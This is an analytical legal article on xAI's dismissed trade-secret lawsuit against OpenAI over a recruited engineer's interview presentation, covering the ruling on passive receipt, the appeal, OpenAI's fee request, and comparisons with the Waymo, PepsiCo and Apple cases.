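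An xAI engineer had confirmed that the slides disclosed secrets, but Lin said this did not show what an OpenAI engineer would have known from experience in the industry. Someone inside xAI can find out which methods the company has published and which it restricts to a few employees. An outsider hears only a description of a technique, and may find it new and clever without knowing whether xAI keeps it secret.

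The first slide bore the words "confidential material", which was probably xAI's best fact. Lin found that the label helped only if she drew three further inferences, and she saw an obvious innocent alternative to each:

- Li showed the interviewers the first slide or read the label aloud. xAI had not alleged that he displayed the slides, so he might have used them only as notes.
- The interviewers took the label to mean that the material was confidential to xAI. Li also had a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI, and Lin thought they could reasonably have connected the label with his promise to keep the recruitment process confidential.
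- The interviewers realised that the material was a trade secret. They might have thought it was merely sensitive, like much of what companies mark confidential.

The explanation based on the nondisclosure agreement is the least convincing. A candidate who promised to keep quiet about a job application would have little reason to put a warning on slides about his current employer's model, and readers would more naturally take the warning to refer to the contents. It is also fairly reasonable to infer that a person who prepared slides showed them. The difference between confidential information and a trade secret is a much bigger obstacle for xAI. Without more detail about the contents, xAI was asking Lin to infer a trade secret from a label that companies put on all sorts of documents.

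Lin applied a demanding legal standard, quoting *In re Century Aluminum* (2013). In that case, the Ninth Circuit said that when only one of two possible explanations can be true, a plaintiff needs something more, such as facts "tending to exclude the possibility that the alternative explanation is true". Two years earlier, in *Starr v. Baca*, the same court had set a lower bar, holding that a complaint survives if the plaintiff's explanation is plausible, even if the defendant's is too. xAI's vague account of the slides would probably have failed under either decision, but the choice between them might have mattered if the account had been fuller.

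xAI's preferred precedent was a dispute between two drug companies. Genentech had accused JHL Biotech of stealing secrets to help it develop biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Motions to Dismiss, Motion for Provisional Relief* (2019), Judge William Alsup let the case continue. He also barred JHL from developing or selling biosimilars that relied on information from Genentech's documents, according to Pink Sheet's *Fate Of JHL Biotech's Biosimilars Uncertain*.

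Lin thought xAI lacked the kind of allegations made against JHL. JHL had allegedly received a technical report marked with Genentech's name, "CONFIDENTIAL" and "Internal Only", along with an instruction not to show it to others. Almost anyone would have realized from that instruction that something was wrong. In *Bal Seal v. Nelson Products* (2016), which she also cited, a company allegedly received technical drawings with notices identifying them as the plaintiff's property. xAI did not allege that the label on Li's slides named xAI, or that Li had asked the interviewers to keep what he told them secret.

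xAI's lawyers pointed out that the slides mentioned xAI and Grok in several places. Lin replied that OpenAI had asked an xAI employee to present a work project, so even an innocent presentation would have mentioned xAI.

She also held that Li's silence in the separate case against him did not support an inference about OpenAI's knowledge.

### Hearing a secret without seeking it

Lin found that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI knew Li was revealing trade secrets, which was enough to reject the disclosure theory. She added that the theory would fail even if xAI had adequately alleged this.

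The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. xAI did not allege that OpenAI had disclosed or used anything from the presentation, so it needed to show that OpenAI had acquired the secrets by hearing them. Lin held that acquisition requires active conduct and that xAI had alleged only "passive receipt". On her reading, listening alone is not acquisition, whatever the listener knows.

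A visitor who sees a stolen painting on a friend's wall has not taken it, even if he knows it is stolen. Hearing a trade secret is only partly similar, because an engineer who hears one still remembers it after he leaves. Receiving information is therefore harder to distinguish from acquiring it than seeing an object is from taking it.

A practical argument supports Lin's reading. If knowingly hearing a trade secret were enough for misappropriation, an expert interviewer who recognised a secret as soon as a candidate mentioned it might have misappropriated it before he could ask the candidate to stop. Lin wrote that such a rule would come "dangerously close" to imposing liability for mere possession.

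Her authorities are less decisive. She cited *Business Solutions v. Ganatra* (2020), a decision by another federal trial judge in California, and *Silvaco*, the state appeal about circuit-design software. Neither binds a federal judge interpreting the DTSA. The *Silvaco* passage she quoted concerns people who come into possession of a secret "inadvertently". The court held that Intel had neither known nor acquired the secret source code, as Cacovean explains in *Downstream Liability in Trade Secret Litigation After Silvaco* (2011). Lin, by contrast, was assuming that OpenAI's engineers had heard the secrets and understood what they were, so *Silvaco* gives only limited guidance about them.

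Judges elsewhere have sometimes given more weight to a recipient's knowledge. Sunstein's *Overzealous Trade Secret Plaintiff Gets His Just Desserts* describes a Utah decision that held a software customer liable because it knew its seller had obtained the underlying code improperly. The *Silvaco* court criticised that decision. The facts also differed, since the customer had a program derived from the code, while xAI did not allege that OpenAI had done anything with Li's information.

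xAI relied on *JustMed v. Byce* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit interpreted Idaho's trade-secret law. The court used a dictionary definition of "acquire" that begins "to come into possession", which a person can do without any effort. Lin replied that the definition did not address the difference between active and passive conduct. That is correct, but it leaves the question open. She cited no Ninth Circuit decision requiring active conduct under the DTSA, so this is probably her most debatable ruling.

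Under the judge's reading, if a rival knowingly listens to a former employer's secrets, the former employer may have to wait to sue until the rival uses or discloses them, which it will rarely be able to see. The DTSA partly addresses this by letting courts issue injunctions against threatened misappropriation, but the former employer would still need evidence of a threat.

Although xAI alleged that OpenAI had asked for the presentation and chosen the interviewers, Lin had already decided that OpenAI had asked about Li's work and not about xAI's secrets. Calling OpenAI's conduct passive makes sense only because of that decision, since a company that asks for the secret itself does not receive it passively.

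The same would probably be true if interviewers invited a candidate innocently but started to pursue a secret during the talk. They might press him for exact figures after he let slip that a secret method existed, photograph a slide they recognised as secret, or ask him to send a copy. xAI alleged nothing like this, so Lin did not have to say where passive receipt ends.

### Four invented interviews

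To test these rules, suppose Dana, the invented engineer from Alder, is now applying for a job at its rival, Birch.

In one interview, Birch's engineers ask Dana to describe a project she is proud of. She talks about training a model and mentions a secret method in passing. It follows directly from Lin's order that Birch is not liable, because the question was routine and Birch did nothing to get the secret. Under Lin's ruling on passive receipt, Birch is not liable even if an interviewer realises that the method is secret, provided that Birch does not then seek more of it, use it or pass it on. If Birch recognised the leak and kept recruiting Dana, Alder could still try the argument about continued interest that Lin left open.

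Suppose instead that an interviewer asks Dana for one of Alder's unpublished training settings, and she tells him. The setting is the size of a penalty that developers often use during reinforcement learning to keep a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Finding a good value may take many expensive experiments.

Lin did not decide a case like this, so the answer is an inference. Birch is probably liable if the value is a trade secret and the interviewer had reason to know that it was secret and that Dana should not reveal it. Dana could not have answered truthfully without disclosing the value, and asking for it is conduct directed at getting it. Birch's best defence would be that the interviewer thought the value was standard or already public and was only checking whether Dana understood the method. If Dana had refused to answer, Birch would not have misappropriated the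 value, however improper the question, because it would not have acquired anything.

A request for files is easier to judge. If Birch asks Dana for the private records of Alder's latest training run and she hands them over, Birch is directly liable, as it was when its recruiter asked for the code. This too is an inference from the statute, but a safe one. Apple made a similar accusation against OpenAI in a lawsuit filed on 10 July 2026. According to The Next Web, Apple alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their interviews. xAI made no comparable allegation about Li.

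In the last interview, Birch asks only a general question and Dana volunteers the value of the penalty. Six months later, Birch uses it to train a model. Under Lin's order, Birch received the value passively, but using it is a separate form of misappropriation. Under the statute, Birch is liable if, when it used the value, it knew or had reason to know that the value came from someone who owed Alder a duty of secrecy, even if the interviewer suspected nothing when Dana disclosed it.

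### When the employer is a direct rival

Lin treated OpenAI's invitation much as she might have treated one from any employer. But OpenAI competed directly with xAI and, according to xAI, was behind in the field Li knew best. Claims Journal reports that xAI also alleged OpenAI knew its forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning. On this account, OpenAI picked a specialist in the methods it needed and put him in front of engineers who could apply them, in the same month that xAI released Grok 4.

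A rival AI company interviewing an xAI engineer does not have to ask for secrets openly. It can expect an ambitious candidate to talk about his newest and best work, and a pointed question may reveal what the company wants. If the law covers only explicit requests, a careful rival will choose its candidates well and ask them broad questions. A hospital hiring the same engineer would have little use for the details of how xAI trained Grok 4, so a judge could reasonably treat its invitation to discuss his work differently from a rival's.

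The counterargument is that honest recruitment looks much the same as recruitment meant to obtain trade secrets. Companies hire specialists to strengthen their weak areas. They ask about recent work because it is the best evidence of what a candidate can do now. Other specialists conduct the interviews because only they can judge the answers. The candidate is also better placed than the interviewer to know what his confidentiality agreement covers, and a broad question lets him choose what to leave out.

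The reply is stronger on the facts xAI alleged, because OpenAI's request was broad. Rivalry should count for more when the question is narrower. If a direct competitor asks for an unpublished number it could use directly in its own training runs, its need for the number is good evidence of why it asked. Lin listed xAI's allegations that OpenAI was "lagging" and had targeted Li, but did not discuss how much weight a judge should give them. That probably did not affect the result here, but it leaves judges less guidance for a closer case.

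### Why xAI could not try again

Under the federal rules, judges should "freely give leave" to amend a complaint "when justice so requires". In *Foman v. Davis* (1962), the Supreme Court listed reasons for refusing, including undue delay, bad faith, unfair harm to the other side, repeated failure to fix earlier faults, and futility. An amendment is futile if the amended complaint would also fail. Judges have especially wide discretion to refuse when a plaintiff has already amended.

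Lin relied on both repeated failure and futility, and the repeated failure is evidence of futility. If a judge tells a plaintiff exactly what is missing and the plaintiff still does not supply it, the plaintiff probably does not have it. Lin cited *Snapkeys v. Google* (2020), another decision from her district, to support ending the case.

The judge wrote that xAI had already had "multiple opportunities" to state a valid claim. That is true but slightly overstates her case, since xAI had only one chance to respond to her own criticisms. However, OpenAI had raised the same objection in October 2025, arguing that xAI had not connected OpenAI's conduct to the alleged thefts, so xAI had known about the problem for months before the first dismissal.

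xAI had also damaged its own position by asking for a six-month pause in March, and Lin now used that request against it. If xAI needed outside evidence to repair its complaint in March, and it had not obtained that evidence by June, Lin had little reason to expect a better complaint in July.

xAI might still have improved one part of the complaint without any help from OpenAI. It could have offered to file Li's slides under seal. If they contained exact settings and results, Lin might have accepted that OpenAI's interviewers had reason to recognise trade secrets.

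This would not have saved the disclosure theory, because OpenAI would still have received the information passively. But it might have revived the argument that OpenAI encouraged Li by continuing to court him, which Lin had rejected only because xAI did not adequately allege knowledge. That is the best reason to think another amendment might have succeeded. xAI would still have had to show that Li gave enough of this detail in the talk, and that OpenAI's later interest encouraged him to take or reveal more. xAI had also passed up the chance to file the slides in March, when it knew that the interviewers' knowledge was in dispute.

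Lin dismissed the case "without leave to amend", which press reports described as "with prejudice". The effect is the same, because the federal rules treat such a dismissal as a decision on the merits unless the judge says otherwise. After the ruling, OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of Musk's "ongoing campaign of harassment", as it had in February, but Lin made no finding about xAI's motives.

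## July 2026 onward: xAI's appeal and OpenAI's request for legal fees

On 13 July 2026, four weeks after Judge Rita Lin dismissed its trade-secret case, xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Hours later, The Next Web reported, OpenAI asked Lin to rule that the suit "should never have been filed" and to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal expenses. Apple had filed its own trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI three days earlier.

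The money matters little to either company, and OpenAI mainly stands to gain a finding that xAI sued in bad faith.

Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. The latest known filing is xAI's opening brief in the appeal, from 24 August. OpenAI has probably answered the brief, and xAI has probably opposed the fee request, because the ordinary deadlines for both have passed.

### How the Ninth Circuit reviews the dismissal

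Three judges will decide the appeal based on the complaint and the lawyers' arguments, without hearing witnesses. Whether a complaint states a valid claim is a legal question, so they will review that part of Lin's ruling without deferring to her. This helps xAI, because they might draw some of the inferences that she refused to draw. For example, they could reject her innocent explanation of the label "confidential material" on the interview slides of Xuechen Li, the engineer at the centre of the case. Even then, they could rule against xAI, because a confidential document doesn't necessarily contain a trade secret.

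The appeals judges will be more deferential about Lin's refusal to let xAI amend again. They will reverse it only if she abused her discretion, not just because they would have been more patient. But she relied partly on futility, and whether any amendment could save a claim is largely a legal question. In *Thinket Ink v. Sun Microsystems* (2004), the Ninth Circuit said that a judge should not refuse leave to amend unless it is clear, on fresh review, that no amendment could save the complaint. xAI therefore needs to tell the appeals court exactly what it would add, most obviously the detail in Li's slides. Lin's other reason, xAI's repeated failure to fix the same fault, is harder to challenge because appeals courts usually leave that judgement to the trial judge.

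xAI also has to overturn the right rulings. To revive the disclosure theory, it must defeat both the ruling on what OpenAI's engineers had reason to know and the ruling on passive receipt. The Ninth Circuit can affirm on the first without deciding the second, and appeals judges often prefer the narrower ground. xAI could then lose without learning whether Lin was right that merely hearing a secret is not acquiring it.

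### What xAI argues

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that OpenAI ran a coordinated campaign to poach its engineers and to acquire trade secrets through them, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). It argued that Lin misapplied the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) and improperly discounted corroborating allegations from former xAI employees. Her decision, it wrote, "sets an impossibly high bar for pleading trade secret claims" and gives bad actors "a roadmap" for evading liability.

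The talk of a campaign is closer to the first amended complaint, which described eight departures, than to the second, which centred on Li. The Ninth Circuit will judge the second amended complaint because it replaced the earlier versions, so the pattern of departures can help xAI only to the extent that this complaint still alleged it. xAI has probably also lost the theories it abandoned in March, including OpenAI's vicarious liability for the engineer Jimmy Fraiture. In *Lacey v. Maricopa County* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff who voluntarily drops a claim and leaves it out of the next complaint cannot revive it on appeal.

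The former employees' accounts would bear directly on inducement if OpenAI interviewed some of them and pressed them for xAI's methods. A judge could then reasonably read the invitation to Li as a similar attempt. Accounts that only confirm that Li took files or prepared a talk would add little, because Lin assumed that Li had copied the code and did not dismiss the case for lack of evidence against him.

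The objection that the bar was impossibly high is most persuasive against the ruling on hearing a secret. Under that ruling, xAI's disclosure claim would have failed even if xAI had alleged that an interviewer recognised every secret on the slides. The objection is less persuasive about the slides, because xAI could have told Lin how much detail they contained without discovery.

Recent appeals rulings offer xAI some encouragement. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a Fourth Circuit decision that revived a trade-secret claim a trial judge had dismissed. The plaintiff had connected the defendants' access to its information with their later competitive use of it, and did not need direct evidence of how they used it. xAI had alleged access, at most, and no use. The Ninth Circuit itself ruled in August 2025 that the DTSA does not require a plaintiff to identify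 its secrets in detail before discovery. The law firm Akin Gump suggested that plaintiffs may therefore get early discovery more easily under the DTSA than under state law. But that ruling concerned how plaintiffs describe their secrets. It did not make it easier to allege OpenAI's conduct and knowledge, the issues over which Lin dismissed xAI's suit.

### Three possible results

Lin dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI cannot bring the same claims again. That bar remains in effect during the appeal, but a ruling for xAI could remove it.

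| Ninth Circuit's decision | What happens next | Can xAI pursue the claims? | OpenAI's request for fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| It affirms. | The case is over unless xAI wins a rehearing or the Supreme Court takes it. | No | Continues |
| It revives one or both theories. | The case returns to the trial court, and discovery can follow. | Yes, on the existing complaint | Fails, at least for now |
| It upholds the dismissal but allows an amendment. | xAI files a third amended complaint, and OpenAI can move to dismiss that too. | Yes, if the new complaint is good enough | Fails, at least for now |

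If the appeals judges revived the lawsuit, they would be deciding only that xAI's allegations, if true, made a plausible case, not that OpenAI had taken anything.

If xAI loses the appeal, the judgment will bar only the claims it brought and others arising from the same events. The Supreme Court said in *Lucky Brand v. Marcel Fashions* (2020) that an earlier judgment generally does not bar claims based on events after the first complaint. If someone at OpenAI began using an xAI secret in 2027, xAI could argue that this was a new wrong, although OpenAI would reply that it was part of the same dispute. The federal rules also let a losing party ask the trial judge to reopen a judgment within a year because of new evidence that it could not have found earlier with reasonable diligence. The criminal investigation of Li is the most likely source of such evidence. Lin has already criticised xAI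 for investigating too late, so xAI would need a good explanation of why it had not found the evidence before.

The Ninth Circuit often takes more than a year to decide a civil appeal, so a decision before mid-2027 would be fairly quick.

### Why winning does not entitle OpenAI to its fees

In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The DTSA makes a few exceptions. A judge may award reasonable fees to the winner if the other side claimed misappropriation in bad faith, sought or opposed the end of an injunction in bad faith, or misappropriated the secret wilfully and maliciously. OpenAI relies on the first exception. Under the statute it can prove bad faith by circumstantial evidence, which helps because companies seldom record an improper motive for suing. Because the statute says "may", Lin can refuse fees even if she finds bad faith.

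Congress did not define "bad faith", and the Ninth Circuit has not settled what it means. In *Gorovenko v. Activate Clean Energy LLC* (2025), the court assumed without deciding that the federal act uses the same test as California's trade-secret statute. Under that test, a defendant must show both that the claim was "objectively specious", meaning that it may appear to have merit but no evidence supports it, and that the plaintiff acted in subjective bad faith, which depends on what the plaintiff knew and why it sued.

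Igor Gorovenko built a prototype for an energy company, demanded more money and then sued it over alleged trade secrets. The trial judge dismissed that claim with prejudice because his own contract contradicted it. He had also sent aggressive messages to the company's directors and to a co-founder's wife. He still did not have to pay the company's legal fees, because the Ninth Circuit found too little evidence that he knew the company had taken nothing. The decision sets no precedent, and the court made some allowance for his having no lawyer. xAI can't expect the same allowance, because it had three law firms, according to Bloomberg Law.

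Other appeals courts word the test differently, and *OpenAI Fires Back* (Tishler, 2025) compares several versions. The Sixth Circuit requires proof that the plaintiff knew its claim was meritless and pursued it for an improper purpose. The Fourth Circuit does not consider a claim to be in bad faith if it has some chance of success. The Seventh Circuit's test is easier for defendants to meet, since either a frivolous claim or an improper purpose can be enough. OpenAI would probably prefer that test because it could rely on xAI's motive alone, but Lin is much more likely to require both a frivolous claim and an improper purpose.

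### Two failed requests

*RJB Wholesale v. Castleberry* is an awkward case for OpenAI. RJB had sued a former employee in Washington state. In October 2018 the trial judge found that RJB's claims were specious and that it had sued for an improper purpose, to prevent competition, and ordered it to pay him $293,711 in fees (Mealey's *Attorney Fees, Costs Awarded to Defendant in Trade Secrets Dispute* (2018)). OpenAI's lawyers make nearly the same accusation against xAI, saying it sued to discourage employees from joining a rival rather than to protect real secrets (Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026)).

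RJB appealed. In *RJB Wholesale, Inc. v. Jeffrey Castleberry* (December 2019), the Ninth Circuit agreed that the claims failed because RJB had not proved any damages, but it reversed the award of fees. Tishler takes the decision to mean that a meritless claim does not justify fees without evidence of an improper motive or an intentional abuse of the courts. That is a reasonable reading, but the trial judge thought he had such evidence. The appeals judges said in one sentence that no circumstances supported a finding of bad faith, and did not explain what was wrong with his finding about competition. Their decision is also unpublished and draws on Washington's general law of bad faith. Lin can therefore distinguish it fairly easily, though she would have to explain why this motive should count for more in xAI's case.

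Judge Lewis Liman of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave much fuller reasons in *Recoop LLC v. Outliers Inc. d/b/a Thesis Nootropics Inc* (2025). Recoop, which sells supplements, accused a competitor, Thesis, of secretly planting tracking code on Recoop's website. Recoop's first complaint did not mention that the founder of Thesis had installed the code while working for Recoop and with its permission. Forensic examiners found none of Recoop's customer data in the Thesis accounts they reviewed. Recoop made little effort to find evidence, and Liman ruled against it without a trial.

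Liman nevertheless refused to award fees, though he called the question close. Recoop knew that an employee who also ran a competitor had installed code that sent data to places Recoop could not identify, so its claim was not wholly baseless at the start. He added that ill will does not prove bad faith, because people who think they have been wronged often feel it. He asked whether the plaintiff knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that its claim had no merit.

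### Did xAI's claim have any basis?

Liman described a specious claim as one with "a complete lack of evidence as to every element". xAI's claim was almost certainly not specious if that description is taken literally, because xAI had its security logs, the admission it says Li made, and Lin's restraining order against Li.

OpenAI can answer that all of this concerned Li, not the company. If a claim is specious whenever the plaintiff has nothing to support one essential element, OpenAI's position is much stronger, given what Lin found missing in February. This reading of the test makes more sense, because a plaintiff should not avoid paying for a baseless accusation against one defendant by proving that someone else stole its files.

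xAI can also point out that Lin allowed it to amend in February, which she would not have done if she had thought the claim hopeless. This is a fair point but a modest one, because such permission is routine. xAI has a better argument in the June order, which left open the theory that knowingly courting a candidate who leaks secrets can be inducement. xAI had a recognised legal theory and a set of slides, but too few facts about what the interviewers understood. Judges dismiss many complaints for that kind of gap without calling them specious.

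The case also ended before discovery, which makes the request unusual. xAI never received OpenAI's records, so OpenAI cannot show, as a defendant who wins after discovery can, that the plaintiff searched them and found nothing. But Lin no longer has to assume that xAI's allegations are true when she considers fees, so OpenAI could submit evidence to support its denial that Li gave a presentation on 13 July 2025. If OpenAI could prove that Li gave no presentation that day, and that xAI had reason to know this, its request would be far stronger.

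### Why did xAI sue?

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk’s xAI Filed Secrets Suit to ‘Bully’ Ex-Workers* (2025) reported that when OpenAI first asserted bad faith, in October 2025, it also said Elon Musk was trying to distract from the failures of his own AI company. OpenAI's best evidence that xAI wanted to frighten staff is still that xAI named five former employees whom it accused only of leaving. Under Liman's approach, xAI could have had that motive and still honestly believed that OpenAI was stealing from it.

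Judges have refused to award legal fees in cases where the facts were worse for the plaintiff. TransPerfect, a translation company, sued a competitor and its owner after a court-ordered auction. According to The TMCA's *Federal Judge Demonstrates High Bar for DTSA Fee Shifting*, the judge indicated that TransPerfect had not sued in good faith and called its conduct "unsavory business", but still held that the defendants had not met the standard for fees. In *Design Gaps v. Hall* (2024), which Tishler also describes, a federal judge in North Carolina dismissed a claim because the plaintiff had not identified a trade secret. He refused fees because even "transparently flawed" pleadings do not prove dishonesty.

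OpenAI has stronger evidence on one narrower matter, the recruiter's link that xAI had presented as a place to upload code. Lin was still dealing with this allegation the following year, so xAI evidently kept some version of it in its amended complaint even after OpenAI produced the emails that explained the link. Repeating the allegation after seeing those emails looks worse than making it in the first place. But it was one allegation among many, and its weakness does not show that xAI disbelieved the rest.

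In March, xAI requested a six-month pause, and OpenAI has already used that request against xAI. The request also helps xAI a little, because a company that knew its accusation was false would be unlikely to ask for time to look for proof.

On the known facts, OpenAI will probably not recover the full amount. The decisions set a high standard for awarding fees, which The Next Web described as higher than "being wrong twice in front of the same judge".

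### A smaller award, or a later one

Lin could award part of the fees OpenAI requested. In *Swarmify v. Cloudflare*, a 2018 case from her own district, the judge made Swarmify liable for the costs of continuing its case after it should have dropped it, but did not hold that it had sued in bad faith from the beginning. Holland & Knight's *Trade Secret Defendant Awarded Fees for “Objectively Specious” DTSA Claims* (2018) recounts that this point came at a mediation, where Cloudflare presented new facts that destroyed the claim.

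OpenAI could point to October 2025, when it produced the emails, or to the dismissal of February 2026. Neither date supports its fee request as well as the mediation did in *Swarmify*. The emails answered only one allegation, and in February Lin expressly invited xAI to try again. It would be odd for her to punish xAI for doing so, unless she decided that xAI knew it had nothing to add.

She may also postpone the decision until the appeals court has ruled, although she keeps the power to decide fees while the appeal is pending. Waiting can be sensible because a fee award may be cancelled if the judgment behind it is reversed. This happened in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), which the Ninth Circuit decided the day after xAI gave notice of its appeal. A maker of components used in producing computer chips had won $40 million from a competitor, along with more than $17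 million in fees. The appeals judges found that the trial judge had wrongly made the competitor disprove part of the claim, so they reversed the verdict and cancelled the fees with it, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets Were Not* (2026) explains. An award to OpenAI would be just as vulnerable if xAI won its appeal, because OpenAI would no longer be the winning party.

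## How far the ruling reaches in other suits over hired AI staff

Judge Lin's June order ended xAI's case in the trial court, but it binds no other judge, even in the same courthouse, and Lin herself could decide a similar case differently. Other judges may adopt her reasoning if it persuades them. They will probably accept what she wrote about interview questions, because they know from hiring law clerks that employers have to ask about past work. Her ruling that merely hearing a secret is not acquiring it has less support in earlier decisions, and a judge who disagrees can point out that she did not need it to dismiss the case.

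A published decision by the Ninth Circuit would carry much more weight, because it would bind every federal trial judge in California and eight other western states. But the Ninth Circuit leaves most of its decisions unpublished, and those set no precedent. A short unpublished ruling against xAI would leave the next judge about as free as before. Even a published decision would not bind judges in New York or Illinois, or California's state courts when they apply the state's trade-secret act. Those state courts follow California's appeal courts, so *Silvaco*, the 2010 case about circuit-design software, matters more there than Lin's ruling.

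Trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler told Ars Technica that AI companies would probably welcome the February dismissal, according to her firm, Beck Reed Riden. She said a plaintiff must show that the competitor received stolen information and used it. That is too strict as a general rule. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed Apple's later suit against OpenAI, points out that acquiring a secret by improper means is enough, even if the competitor never uses it.

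### Inevitable disclosure outside California

Outside California, some courts accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure and will bar someone from a new job that is too similar to the old one. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and distribution plans for the coming year when Quaker, which then sold Gatorade and Snapple, hired him. Although PepsiCo did not show that he had taken any documents, the federal appeals court in Chicago, applying Illinois law, upheld an order that kept him out of the Quaker job for about five months. The judges thought he could hardly make decisions about Quaker's drinks without using what he knew of PepsiCo's plans, and his lack of candour about leaving made them less willing to trust him.

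The doctrine fits AI research unusually well because researchers can remember much of what a competitor would like to know, such as which mixture of training data failed or which method stopped working in larger models. A forensic examiner cannot delete those memories. This also makes the doctrine harsh, because the more researchers have learned, the more jobs a court could bar them from, even if they have taken nothing and intend to keep their promises.

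A California appeals court gave that objection priority in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at Schlage, a lock company, handled its Home Depot account before moving to a direct competitor, Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but had not promised not to compete. The court reasoned that an order based on inevitable disclosure would impose that promise on him afterwards, without his consent, even though California would not have enforced it if he had made it. Since 2024, the state has also applied its ban on such promises to agreements signed outside the state.

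Employers cannot use the DTSA to avoid California's ban in federal court. The act forbids injunctions that keep a person from taking a job or that conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work. A judge can still order someone to return files or stay off a particular project if there is evidence of a threat to misuse secrets.

These limits apply only to injunctions under the DTSA. An employer in Illinois can add a state claim to the same lawsuit and ask for an order under Illinois law, and an employer in Pennsylvania may be able to do the same. In *Bimbo Bakeries v. Botticella* (2010), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law upheld an order that kept an executive from joining the maker of Hostess cakes. He was one of a handful of people who knew how to make Thomas' English muffins, and the trial judge did not believe his explanation for opening confidential files in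 his last days at work.

Most of these cases concern orders against the employee, whereas xAI wanted to hold the new employer liable. *Molon Motor v. Nidec* (2017), a Chicago case, is closer to xAI's failed claim about Jimmy Fraiture, the engineer who allegedly copied source code and then joined OpenAI. Molon, which makes electric motors, alleged that its head of quality control copied confidential files to a portable drive before taking a similar job at Nidec, a direct competitor. Molon sued only Nidec, and it had no direct evidence that anyone there had used the files. Judge Edmond Chang let the case continue because he thought the rivalry, the similar work and the range of secrets supported an inference that the information would inevitably reach Nidec.

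Lin refused to draw a very similar inference about Fraiture, so a plaintiff with evidence like xAI's might well reach discovery in Chicago. xAI itself would still have struggled there, because it alleged that Fraiture had deleted the code before he started at OpenAI.

An AI company in California cannot easily move its dispute to Illinois. Since 2017, California has let employees who live and work there void contract terms that would send their disputes to another state or deprive them of California's protections, unless they had their own lawyer when they agreed. Before then, courts had applied other states' law to Redmond and Botticella, though both had worked in California. The differences between states' laws matter more to companies whose staff work outside California.

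### What connected Uber to Waymo's files

Even in California, a former employer can get much further than xAI did if it can connect the new employer to the files a departing employee took. Waymo did this in its 2017 lawsuit against Uber. Anthony Levandowski helped lead Google's self-driving-car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files, including designs for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. He left the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving-truck company that Uber bought in 2016 for a reported $680 million.

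Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. A supplier had mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board, and the board looked very much like Waymo's own design.

The best evidence of what Uber knew came from its preparations to buy Otto. Levandowski had discussed the venture with Uber before he left Google. In March 2016 he told Uber's executives that he still had disks of Google material, and investigators hired for the purchase then reported that he had kept Google's files. Uber had also agreed to protect him financially against some claims Google might bring over his departure. That agreement could have been ordinary caution in a large purchase, but together with the disks it made it hard to believe that Uber didn't know about the material. Uber argued in its defence that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had told Levandowski the company wanted none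 of it.

In May 2017 Judge William Alsup, who later heard the *Genentech* case that xAI relied on, found that Uber knew or should have known about the files. He also thought some of the information had probably reached Uber's own lidar work. He ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from lidar, but did not bar the company from employing him. Levandowski, like Li, invoked the Fifth Amendment, and Uber fired him that month.

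Waymo obtained the investigators' report seven months after it sued, once an appeals court had refused to let Levandowski keep it private. This supports xAI's argument that the evidence of an employer's knowledge is usually in the employer's own records. But Waymo already had a drawing of something Uber was building when it sued, while xAI had nothing comparable from inside OpenAI.

The trial began on 5 February 2018, and the companies settled four days later, before the jury reached a verdict. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, then worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick, expressed regret but said he did not believe any secrets had reached Uber.

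Waymo might have lost. It originally claimed more than a hundred secrets but took only eight to trial, and Alsup had doubted early on that some of its ideas were secret. The case shows what evidence can get a plaintiff to trial, but it left no final decision on when a new employer is liable. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file, and President Trump pardoned him the following January, but the plea did not establish that Uber had used anything.

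### Apple's allegations beside xAI's

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI in the federal district where Lin sits, in a case about hardware rather than AI models. OpenAI is developing consumer devices and, according to Apple, employs more than 400 former Apple employees. Apple also sued two of them and io Products, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary. Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, worked at Apple for 24 years and oversaw product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026.

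OpenAI is the defendant in both xAI's and Apple's cases and makes much the same argument in each. In the Apple case, it accuses Apple of presenting "ordinary job interviews" as misappropriation, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). The Next Web wrote that the two cases raise "almost identical questions", and the legal questions are similar, but it was wrong that OpenAI would now have to argue the other side. Apple alleges much stronger facts than xAI did. The table gives each plaintiff's version, and no court has decided whether either is true.

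| | What xAI alleged | What Apple alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | OpenAI asked Li to present a past project. | OpenAI told interviewees to bring designs, prototypes and parts from their work at Apple. |
| Knowledge | Specialist engineers heard a talk based on slides labelled "confidential material". | A former Apple executive made requests for Apple's material. |
| Receipt | Li described xAI's training methods in the talk. xAI did not trace its source code to OpenAI. | Candidates brought Apple material to interviews, and Liu downloaded Apple files after joining OpenAI. |
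| Use | None by OpenAI | OpenAI used Apple's information to develop its own devices. |

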